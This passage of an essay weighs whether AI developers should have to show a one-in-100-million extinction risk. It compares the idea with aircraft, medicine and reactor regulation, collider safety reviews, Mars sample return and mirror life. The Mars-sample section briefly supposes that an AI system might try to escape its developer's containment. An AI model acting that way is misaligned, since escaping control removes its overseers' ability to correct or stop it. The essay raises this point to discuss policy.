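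The FAA states that its values are not accident-rate goals. AVweb's *NTSB* reports that US airlines had about one fatal accident per 16.3 million flight-hours from 2001 to 2017. That rate is about 60 times one per billion hours, but much lower than the one per million hours from which the British started.

Aircraft also became much safer before the FAA published its one-in-a-billion target in 1982. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* lists 17 fatal accidents for US airlines in 1.13 billion aircraft-miles in 1960, or one per 66 million miles. In 1970 there were eight in 2.69 billion, or one per 336 million. Accident rates vary from year to year, but a fivefold fall is large. By 2010 there was one fatal accident in 7.5 billion miles. The target may have helped to preserve the gains as aircraft grew more complex, which was the FAA's stated purpose, but it can't have caused the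 earlier improvement.

### What the aviation number leaves out

An aircraft manufacturer can't show that a design is safe by calculation alone. In its guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to assume that any single component will fail, however reliable, and to show that the aircraft would survive. A calculated probability of one in a billion does not count if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another way to show that it complies with the underlying rule.

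The FAA also applies the numbers only to hazards it calls "statistically controllable". For complex software, it relies heavily on development assurance, which means checking how engineers wrote, reviewed and tested a program. It has also dropped the probability requirement where nobody could meet it. For example, the risk from faulty evacuation equipment depends on how an emergency unfolds, and the FAA could not define scenarios in which a manufacturer could demonstrate compliance, so it exempted the equipment and asked for particular design features or reliability tests instead.

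That exemption is a useful precedent for critics of a numerical target for AI, because an aviation regulator changed the test and let the aircraft fly when the required probability could not be demonstrated. But the exemption applied to one category of equipment, and the aircraft still had to satisfy all the regulator's other rules.

In the debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball said that the FAA does not require anyone to prove that a plane won't crash. He described a system of "affirmative statements" about subsystems, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than about the aircraft as a whole. He is right that the FAA sets no maximum probability of a crash and that manufacturers do much of the work component by component.

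But he understates what they have to show. Their analysis must cover the whole aircraft and how its systems can interact. For each catastrophic failure condition, they must provide convincing evidence that it will not occur during the life of that aircraft type. Tegmark replied that the government wants to know how many hours an aircraft flies on average before a failure. That is closer to the FAA's method, if "a failure" means each failure condition taken separately.

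### The 737 MAX

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Its flight-control software included a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. False readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft.

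The fleet had made roughly half a million flights by then, so it had suffered one fatal crash per 250,000 flights. Flying's *Last Year Was Good For Airline Safety Despite Boeing Issues* gives a worldwide rate for 2019 of one fatal accident per two million flights, an eighth of the fleet's rate. This one failure condition had destroyed aircraft more than a thousand times as often as the limit of one per billion flight-hours allows.

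Boeing's main error was to rate an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. Its analysts assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The FAA's guidance allows a major failure condition to occur about once in 100,000 flight-hours, and two accidents in more than a million hours are within that limit. The ban on single points of failure applies to catastrophic conditions, so under that rating MCAS's reliance on one sensor did not violate it.

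Boeing could therefore have calculated the failure rate correctly and still been badly wrong about safety. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had warned that a sound calculation can mislead if the model behind it is flawed. In 2020 Congress ordered changes to certification, and the FAA now asks manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly.

Strigini, whose work with Littlewood showed how little testing can establish about very rare failures, said in a message quoted by Chambers (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the FAA can see from the statistics that most large airliners turned out to have low accident rates. But when the FAA certifies a new type, he said, it can't easily tell whether that type will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design.

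### Medicines: approval without a number

American drug companies once needed no permission to sell a new medicine. A 1906 law penalised false labelling but did not require safety tests. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. If the agency raised no objection within 60 days, sales could usually begin. A 1962 law required the FDA's explicit approval, as well as evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug works.

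Neither law sets a maximum probability of harm, and there is no single limit that every drug must meet. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits, so a side effect that is tolerable in a treatment for advanced cancer would rule out a new headache pill. Tegmark described the process in much the same way in the debate. He said that companies measure the side effects and benefits, and experts without a financial stake judge whether the drug does more good than harm. He did not mention a limit for all drugs.

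Tegmark was badly wrong about thalidomide, however. He said that doctors gave the drug to pregnant women in the United States and that it caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. Companies sold thalidomide in dozens of other countries from the late 1950s, and common estimates are that around 10,000 babies worldwide were born with malformations.

The FDA did not approve thalidomide in the early 1960s. An American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more. She was concerned at first about reports of nerve damage, before anyone had publicly linked the drug to birth defects. The company withdrew its application in March 1962. It had already given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called clinical trials, and the FDA later counted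 17 affected births in the country.

The true history is a better argument for requiring approval than Tegmark's version. The United States avoided most of the harm because the company had to prove its drug was safe, and the reviewer, Kelsey, judged that it had not. But the case doesn't support a numerical target, because Kelsey had none to apply. She refused to accept the company's evidence because it was poor, not because she had calculated the chance of birth defects and found it too high.

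### What a drug trial can rule out

A typical application today might rest on trials in a few thousand people. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 participants suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If ten million people then take the drug, as many as 10,000 of them could suffer it. A side effect that strikes one person in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of not appearing in the trial at all:

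(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.74

A 1994 international guideline, which the FDA adopted, suggests giving a drug meant for long-term use against a non-life-threatening condition to about 1,500 people, including at least 100 for a full year. According to the guideline, if none of those 100 has a given serious reaction, its rate over the year is probably no higher than 3%. This figure is about as close as general drug regulation comes to a numerical limit, and it describes what the evidence can show more than what risk is acceptable.

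The FDA went further in 2008, after a dispute over whether the diabetes drug rosiglitazone caused heart attacks. It asked makers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes to rule out, before approval, an increase of more than 80% in cardiovascular risk. They usually then had to rule out an increase of more than 30%, if necessary with another trial after the drug went on sale. Companies met the demand by running trials in thousands of patients. Both limits were relative to a comparison group, whose heart attacks and strokes researchers could count.

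Safety problems can emerge after a drug is approved. Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them, or 32%, the FDA later issued a public safety warning or added its most prominent warning to the label, or the product left the market for safety reasons. Half of the affected products had their first such event more than four years after approval.

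Only three of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons, so a later warning seldom meant that approval had been a mistake. A warning may also tell doctors how to use a drug that is still worth having. But the study does show that much of a drug's risk is discovered only after approval, among patients taking it.

### Reactors: licences first, probabilities later

Unlike aviation and medicine, nuclear power required government approval from the start. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors, but only with a federal licence, and the first large privately financed American plant started up around 1960. The law requires adequate protection of public health and safety but does not define "adequate" as a probability.

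Early nuclear regulators had no reliable way to calculate the probability of a serious accident. They asked the designer to identify the worst accident that experts thought credible and to show that the plant's containment and other safeguards could cope with it. They judged anything worse too unlikely to consider. Dozens of US reactors were running on this basis when a team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975.

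Rasmussen's team used fault trees and related methods on two plants and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. But the study had drawn attention to small leaks and operators' errors, which both contributed to the accident, and regulators took its methods more seriously afterwards.

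The commission adopted safety goals in 1986. People often run together three harms that have very different limits:

| Harm | US figure, per year | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage: the fuel overheats and begins to melt | 1 in 10,000 per reactor | Guideline that the commission endorsed in 1990 |
| Large release: much of the radioactive material escapes | 1 in 1 million per reactor | Guideline that the commission proposed for study in 1986 |
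| Death of a person living nearby, soon after an accident | about 1 in 2 million | Goal of 1986: a thousandth of the risk of death from all other accidents |

Core damage need not lead to a large release. If the core melts once in 10,000 years and the containment fails in one such accident out of 100, a large release should occur once in a million years. Even then, a person nearby may escape if the wind blows the other way or the authorities evacuate in time. For its goal for deaths, the commission worked out an acceptable risk from the risks people already live with, which is similar to Russell's reasoning about asteroids.

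*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, an operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The upper limit is the same number as the American guideline for core damage, but it applies to a person's death, which is far less likely than core damage.

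### Does the law limit meltdowns to one in 10,000 years?

Tegmark told Ball that the law requires a company to calculate the risk of a meltdown and show that it is below one in 10,000 years "to even get permission to start building". That number matches the US guideline for core damage, but Congress never put it into law, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 policy statement did not make meeting its goals a condition of each licence. Koessler and colleagues describe US nuclear regulators as using risk thresholds indirectly, to decide which safety measures are adequate.

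The requirement to calculate risk also came late. In 1988 the commission asked owners to examine existing plants for vulnerability to severe accidents. It did not make a full probabilistic assessment a standard part of applications under its newer licensing process until 2007, long after most of today's American reactors had started up. Tegmark's description fits recent requirements for new reactors much better than it fits the industry's history.

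Russell's figures for meltdowns, one in a million or one in ten million per year, are 100 to 1,000 times stricter than the American guideline. They look more like the risks designers calculate for new plants. Westinghouse, for example, put the chance of core damage in its AP1000 at about one in two million per year. A designer's calculation is weaker evidence than an operating record, and a regulator that accepts a design does not thereby require all other plants to match its calculated risk.

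### The accident record

The world has about 440 power reactors. If each had exactly a one in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage, there would be one such accident about every 23 years:

10,000 ÷ 440 ≈ 23

Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total. Three major accidents caused severe core damage in that time, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. This is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. Fukushima destroyed three cores, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Counting several smaller accidents, mostly at early plants, would raise the rate further.

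The record is somewhat worse than one in 10,000, but three accidents are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 32,000 to one in 2,300. That range includes both the guideline and the 1975 estimate of one in 20,000, but it excludes an average risk of one in a million. Past reactors therefore did not come close to meeting Russell's figures, though the newest designs may.

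Large releases fit the American guideline much less well. Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radioactive material, which is a rate of one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years, 100 times the proposed limit of one per million. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. But neither plant was American, and Chernobyl lacked the kind of containment building that Western regulators expected. US reactors have had one severely damaged core and no large release in well over 4,000 reactor-years, which is far too short a record to confirm that they meet the limit.

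### How much of the critics' claim is true

| Industry in the United States | First use | Approval compulsory | First official number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | First powered flight in 1903; air mail from 1918 | 1927 | 1982 | One failure condition, per flight-hour |
| Medicines | Long before modern regulation | 1938 | No general limit | Not applicable |
| Power reactors | Late 1950s | 1954, before the first private plants | 1986 | Deaths near the plant; core damage from 1990 |

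The critics are right that none of the three industries had to show at the outset that its chance of causing a disaster was below a fixed figure. The United States licensed aircraft for more than half a century before the FAA published a numerical target, and reactors for about three decades before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals. Medicines still have no general numerical limit. The figures that regulators later adopted for aircraft and reactors served mostly to guide expert judgement, and experts could overrule them.

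Aircraft, medicines and reactors all now need approval before sale or operation, and the applicant has to supply the evidence. In the debate, Ball did not dispute that the country needs something like an FDA, but he thought the agency was a poor analogy for AI regulation. He argued that a regulator of such a general technology would need either very broad powers or very narrow ones, and he doubted that politicians would keep them narrow.

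Regulators have often required approval before a product could be used, and have sometimes refused it because the evidence was poor, as Kelsey did with thalidomide. They have rarely made a very small probability of disaster the condition for a new technology's first use. A regulator following these precedents could still refuse to approve an AI system whose developer had no convincing safety case, but it would be judging the quality of the evidence and could approve a system that had not met a target of one in 100 million.

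## Is AI being held to a standard that nothing else is held to?

Regulators did not ask the makers of aircraft, medicines or reactors to show a tiny probability of disaster before first use, so a critic may suspect that people who ask the same of AI developers have already decided against AI. This kind of complaint gets its name from Scott Alexander's blog post *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). An isolated demand for rigor is a strict standard of evidence that someone applies to one case but not to comparable ones.

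Alexander's main example is Heraclitus, the Greek philosopher who held that nobody can step into the same river twice. Alexander imagines him as a cattle rustler in the Old West. When ranchers catch him, he argues that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the cow he took is not the cow they owned. But he still expects the bank to give him back his own money next week. In another example, an official rejects study after study that supports a minimum wage, each time for a sound reason, then accepts a weak result from six restaurants because it supports the opposite conclusion.

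Alexander asks whether people would apply their argument to every other case as readily as to the one in dispute. He has no objection to a statistician who is equally hard on everything. Applying this test to AI requires naming comparable cases and finding out whether they faced the same standard. If they did not, a relevant difference may still explain why.

### Electricity, computers and the internet

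Aircraft and reactors are fairly narrow products, so critics of numerical targets have a better comparison in technologies that, like AI, spread into nearly everything. No government asked the inventors of electric power, computers or the internet for an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe. Electricity, which Thomas Edison began supplying to Manhattan from his Pearl Street station in 1882, started fires and killed line workers, and engineers and insurers wrote wiring codes in response. Computers came to run power grids, payments and weapons, and the internet linked them and exposed them to attack.

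If an official in 1882 had demanded proof that electricity would never contribute to human extinction, Edison could not have provided it. An electrical engineer could not provide it today, since both nuclear weapons and AI depend on electric power. Requiring such proof would have stopped electrification, and few people think that would have been wise.

Proponents accept this history but say that AI is different. People learned to use electricity safely because its accidents were small enough to survive and study. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how American investigators traced a fatal airline accident to a fatigue crack in a single fan blade and compared it with cracks in more than 20 other blades. The page argues that nobody will be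 able to learn from trial and error in this way if the first serious failure of a superintelligent system kills everyone.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He draws on Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, who points out that hospitals and courts deliberately use different standards of evidence. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart patients because missing a heart attack is the worse mistake, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting the innocent is worse. On this view, a standard can be unusually strict for AI without being unfair.

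AI might fail in small ways first, as electricity did, and people could then learn from those failures. The proponents' case therefore depends on a catastrophe arriving before smaller failures have taught developers enough to prevent it.

Price's rule also concerns when to take a risk seriously, which people can do without forbidding the activity while they study it. Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. Price does offer this rate as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species, but he does not say what in AI corresponds to a flight. If it is a year, his limit is ten times looser than Russell's one in 100 million. If it is each use of a chatbot, his limit would permit a catastrophe within hours.

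### The arithmetic of scale

How strict the target is depends on what one counts. The usual method multiplies the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill, which gives the expected number of deaths. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, Russell's target works out as follows:

8,200,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 82 deaths per year

| Yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths per year |
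|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,200 |
| 1 in 100 million | 82 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 8 |

The World Health Organization estimates that road traffic kills about 1.19 million people a year. A one in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction, the same figure as the American guideline for reactor core damage, would cause about two-thirds as many expected deaths. Russell's target would allow about 82 expected deaths a year, roughly 14,500 times fewer than the roads cause. A critic can say that no other useful technology has to be that safe. A proponent can answer that 82 deaths a year is still a real toll, and that a company would struggle to get permission for a product certain to kill that many bystanders every year.

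Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, used the second argument against his own profession. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) examined claims that a new particle collider could not destroy the Earth. One group of physicists had put the risk below two in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life and called this limit "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that no government would have authorised the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro de Rújula, who led a panel on the subject at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

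Kent had the better of this exchange, because expected deaths are a standard way to compare risks of different sizes. But they leave out a good deal:

- Eighty-two expected deaths from extinction would not be 82 funerals a year. In almost every year nobody would die, and in one year everybody would. Most risk analysts think people should pay extra to avoid a gamble like that, so the 82 understates how bad the risk is.
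- The figure ignores everyone who would have lived later. Kent supposed that ten billion people could live at a time for another billion years, with lifespans of a century. That makes 10^17 future lives, about ten million times the present population.
- Nothing is subtracted for benefits. A technology that saved more than 82 lives a year might be worth the risk by this measure, although the comparison gets harder if future lives count as well.
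- Consent does not enter into it. NASA limits the chance of killing a rocket's crew to one in 270, a high risk by most standards, but astronauts volunteer.

Kent also asked what limit would be consistent with rules already in force. British guidelines on nuclear waste did not accept a risk above one in a million per year of an event that would typically kill about five people. Spreading the same expected harm over six billion people gives:

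(1/1,000,000 × 5) ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000,000,000,000 per year

That is one in a quadrillion, and Kent wanted the actual risk to be far lower. By this reasoning, Russell's target is at least ten million times too lenient. Counting future lives lowered Kent's limit to one in 10^22, which would make the target 100 trillion times too lenient.

Measuring the risk to each person leads to the opposite conclusion. If the yearly chance of extinction is one in 100 million, that is also each person's yearly chance of dying in it. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of one in a million to a member of the public as broadly acceptable, so Russell's target is 100 times stricter. Because his target is strict under the rule that protects individuals but lax under a rule that limits total deaths, neither side can show that it is out of line with other industries without first choosing between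 these measures.

Kent's paper is also relevant to where Russell got the number. Some people involved in policy at CERN and at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where the collider stood, had discussed an "asteroid test". Under this test, an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Russell used much the same asteroid risk as one end of his range. Kent said that many thoughtful people find the test reasonable, but he rejected it because the existence of an unavoidable danger does not normally give anyone the right to impose another that could be avoided. He added that engineers may be able to deflect asteroids, so even the natural risk is not fixed.

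### Igniting the atmosphere

AI is better compared with activities whose own experts asked beforehand whether the work could destroy everything. Electricity is a poor comparison in this respect, because nobody with relevant expertise warned Edison that it might end the world.

Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the heat of the first atomic bomb could make the nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion. Each fusion would release energy, and if that energy heated the neighbouring air enough, the reaction would spread around the planet. They had a similar worry about hydrogen in the oceans.

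If Anyone Builds It cites Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as an example of how seriously scientists should treat such a danger. It says he decided before the calculations that he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. That limit is 300 times looser than Russell's target, although it applied to a single project rather than to every year. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

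The evidence for the story is weaker than the page implies. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces it to a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported a conversation with Compton. She added that calculation "proved the figures slightly less", and the project went on. No known calculation produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". When Kent asked about the number in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Kent still thought Compton had probably told Buck the number, because he never corrected her.

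The physicists relied on an argument about energy. In a report dated 1946, a year after the first test, three of them explained why the air would lose heat as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, whatever temperature the bomb produced. Where they lacked data, they assumed the most dangerous value. They still mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. Bethe's "impossible" was a little stronger than the report's conclusion. The warning from Ord and colleagues about flawed arguments applies even to a claimed probability of zero.

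No official set a limit on the risk before the test, and nobody showed that the risk was below any stated limit. But the physicists could explain why the disaster should not happen, using laws they had tested in other settings.

### Particle colliders

In 1999, Brookhaven was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together on Long Island. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risks, a physicist answering fears about black holes seems to have set off a new worry about strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of matter with many strange quarks, particles not found in ordinary atoms. Some kinds of strangelet might convert all the matter they touched into more strange matter until they had consumed the Earth.

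Brookhaven consulted four physicists, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, who explained in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that a strangelet disaster would require four things to be true at once: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to matter, the collider can make such a lump, and the lump is negatively charged, since atomic nuclei would repel a positive one. Theory counted against each of these, and the physicists considered the disaster "firmly excluded".

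They also looked for evidence that did not rest on theory alone. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years in collisions much like those in the machine. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should no longer exist. By Kent's reading of their revised figures, the Moon's survival showed that the risk over RHIC's ten years was at most two in 100 billion on favourable assumptions, but only that it was at most one in 100,000 on the most cautious ones. The cautious limit corresponds to 60,000 expected deaths over the ten years, and its annual rate of about one in a million is 100 times Russell's target.

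Even that overstates the evidence. Kent later pointed out that if the risk were exactly at the stated limit, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. By the rule of three, a limit at 95% confidence would be about three times higher. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) had already described ways strangelets might be dangerous on Earth without having destroyed anything in space, though these did not affect the theoretical arguments.

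In the first version of their review, the physicists said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, they removed the phrase and declined to say what probability would be acceptable. RHIC started up in 2000. A regulator applying Russell's target would have refused permission if they relied on the cautious evidence from the Moon, but granted it if they accepted the theoretical argument.

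The Large Hadron Collider raised the same question at higher energies, and CERN commissioned its own review. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, counted how often cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of the collider's whole programme. Their counts show how much the choice of evidence matters once one applies the rule of three:

| What survived | Equivalent collider programmes | 95% upper limit on the risk of one programme |
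|---|---|---|
| The Earth | about 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| The Sun | about 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion |
| The stars of the visible universe | about 10^31 | 3 in 10^31 |

The limits hold only if natural collisions are equivalent to those in the collider, but anything a cosmic ray creates is moving fast and might pass through the Earth, while a particle created in the collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast particles, and these stars still exist. Distant stars also avoid a problem with using the Earth's survival as evidence, which is that nobody would be here to record its destruction.

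The safety review found no basis for "any conceivable threat" and set no limit on the acceptable probability of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the collider. Four of the safety review's five authors worked at CERN, and Kent had objected to this kind of arrangement. He wanted assessments to include experts with no stake in the experiment, and he wanted the acceptable risk agreed before anyone knew whether the experiment could meet it.

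Physicists could give these answers because similar collisions had already happened many times in nature and because well-tested laws govern what happens in a collision. AI developers have neither advantage. No planet is known to have hosted a superintelligent system for a billion years and survived, and no theory predicts what a large neural network will do as reliably as physics predicts how hot air loses energy. The lack of an answer does not make an activity safer, though a critic may think it unfair to ask AI developers for what only physics can supply. If physicists had found no reason to think the atmosphere would survive, the difficulty of the calculation would not have justified the test.

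### Martian samples and mirror life

Biology offers two cases without such convenient evidence, and in one of them scientists did agree on a number. Anyone planning to bring rock from Mars to Earth has to allow for the small chance that it contains living things. In 2012 a committee of the European Science Foundation recommended keeping the chance of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle larger than a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre below one in a million. It based the size on the smallest known biological particles that can carry genes.

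The limit applies to the chance of a release, not the harm that might follow. Engineers can estimate how often seals leak or a capsule breaks on landing, and they can add containers and sterilise the outer surfaces until the chance of a release is low enough. Nobody can calculate the chance that Mars has life and that this life would damage the Earth. No spacecraft has brought samples back from Mars, so nobody has had to prove compliance for a real return.

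An AI rule on the same pattern would limit the chance that a system escapes its developer's control, regardless of how likely an escape is to cause extinction. Russell moves toward this by applying his target to loss of control. Developers would still have to show that their containment works, which is harder than for a box of rocks because an AI system might try to escape.

Mirror life is a closer parallel to a rule against building something. The proteins and DNA of all known organisms have a consistent handedness, like a screw thread, and a mirror bacterium would be made of their mirror images. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that few predators or viruses might be able to attack them. They thought creating one was at least a decade away, and said nobody should try unless compelling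 evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

That is a conditional prohibition, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed and sets no maximum probability. Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells themselves, and they stopped before any accident and without a precise risk estimate. But they gave up little by stopping, because no company sold mirror bacteria and they left researchers free to make mirror-image molecules, which have most of the foreseeable medical uses. Frontier AI already has customers, and the value of what a halt would give up is a separate question.

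These cases weaken the charge that AI is being singled out, but they do not remove it. When experts have raised a credible possibility of worldwide and irreversible harm, others have repeatedly asked for a convincing answer before the activity went ahead. They have seldom asked for a number, and the one formal limit among these cases concerns the release of a particle. Russell's insistence on an answer in advance has good precedents, but none of these cases supports his demand for a limit of one in 100 million on extinction itself.

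### The opposite accusation

Some critics think AI already gets preferential treatment. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have escaped the risk thresholds that govern other dangerous technologies. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. They are mainly concerned with armed forces and critical infrastructure, where AI companies now offer general-purpose models.

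Their history starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. Starr proposed that a nuclear plant should never expose a person to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000, and that designers should aim far lower. Khlaaf and Myers West give his design target inconsistently, as both one in 100 million and 0.1 deaths per million people, which is one in ten million. Either figure is close to the individual risk that Russell's target would allow. Starr also thought that technical experts should calculate risks and elected governments should decide which are acceptable.

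According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies have taken over that decision. The companies promise that their models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining the phrase or setting a numerical limit. They also borrow terms such as "safety case" from engineering and change their meaning. In engineering, a safety case shows that a system meets a threshold that somebody else has set for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that one company's framework instead derives a target from the safety case itself.

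This supports the proponents on one point, since demanding a numerical threshold from AI would extend an old practice. But it does not support Russell's target. Khlaaf and Myers West call existential risks "speculative" and think companies use them, along with talk of an arms race with China, to justify weaker standards. They also reject any attempt to show that a general-purpose model is safe in the abstract, because safety depends on how it is used. The strictest level in the engineering scale they cite requires a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Equipment makers can meet that level, but a failure rate per use is a different kind of quantity from a yearly chance of extinction.

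### Whether extinction is credible

The distinction between AI and electricity depends on extinction being a real possibility, which many critics deny. Price quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", and critics in the *Washington Post* who said that the claims sounded closer to religion than to research. If these critics are right, AI belongs in the same category as electricity and the internet, and a limit on extinction risk as strict as those for nuclear reactors is as arbitrary for AI as it would have been for electricity.

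Price replies that critics need to be extremely sure before they dismiss extinction, and that even a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong is too large to ignore. The 0.01% that Ball estimated in his debate with Tegmark is a tenth of that, but even spread over a century, it would mean about 8,200 expected deaths a year if the outcome were extinction.

Critics can apply Alexander's test to this reasoning. Proponents demand proof of safety to one in 100 million, yet accept as evidence of danger a figure that Russell himself called a "seat of the pants guess". They resemble the official who rejected good studies and welcomed the six restaurants. Douglas's emergency room example is a partial defence, because a doctor rightly needs less evidence to act on a possible heart attack than to conclude that a patient is healthy. But the doctor knows from past patients how often such symptoms are serious,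 and nobody has comparable records for AI.

If weak evidence of an enormous harm is enough to justify blocking something, anybody can block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that this is a fair concern, but answers that the problem arises from tiny probabilities, and leading AI researchers think the danger is far more likely than that. Other leading researchers, including LeCun, disagree, so this answer depends partly on which experts one trusts.

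Physicists have also had to answer one disaster scenario after another. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, citing Compton's figure of three in a million. After Bethe rebutted him, Dudley proposed further ways it might happen. Jaffe and colleagues remarked that no limit on a risk is possible if one allows "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". In physics, established theory eventually gives people grounds to stop considering new scenarios. AI researchers have no comparable theory, so it is hard for skeptics to dismiss the danger and equally hard for developers to satisfy the people who fear it.

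## What happened when laws demanded what an industry could not yet show?

Legislators have sometimes set standards that no company could yet meet in order to make industry invent the means, an approach called technology-forcing. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) calls the US Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous American example. Carmakers eventually met its limits, though years late. Other laws stopped an activity for decades because their conditions were not met.

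### Cleaner cars, years late

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars, starting with the 1975 model year, to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 models. It also required a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides starting with the 1976 model year.

Car manufacturers said they could not meet the requirements of the 1970 Clean Air Act. Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a collection of industry warnings, quotes their trade association telling senators that companies "would be forced to shut down". Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president at Ford, said the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles".

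But the engineers had earlier work to build on. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, the inventor Eugene Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter by the late 1950s. A converter passes exhaust over metals such as platinum, which help turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. The government accused carmakers of conspiring for years to keep emission controls off the market, and the carmakers settled the antitrust case in 1969.

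But John German, a former official of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told Hagerty that the government mandated technology "that nobody knew how to do at the time". Both accounts can be true, because chemists understood the reaction but no company had mass-produced a converter that would last the 50,000 miles the Act required. The lead in ordinary petrol also ruined the catalyst, so the EPA made larger filling stations sell unleaded petrol from July 1974.

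The Act also let a manufacturer ask the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year. The EPA could agree if the manufacturer proved that it had tried in good faith and that the technology was not available. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused the first requests in 1972, and the companies sued.

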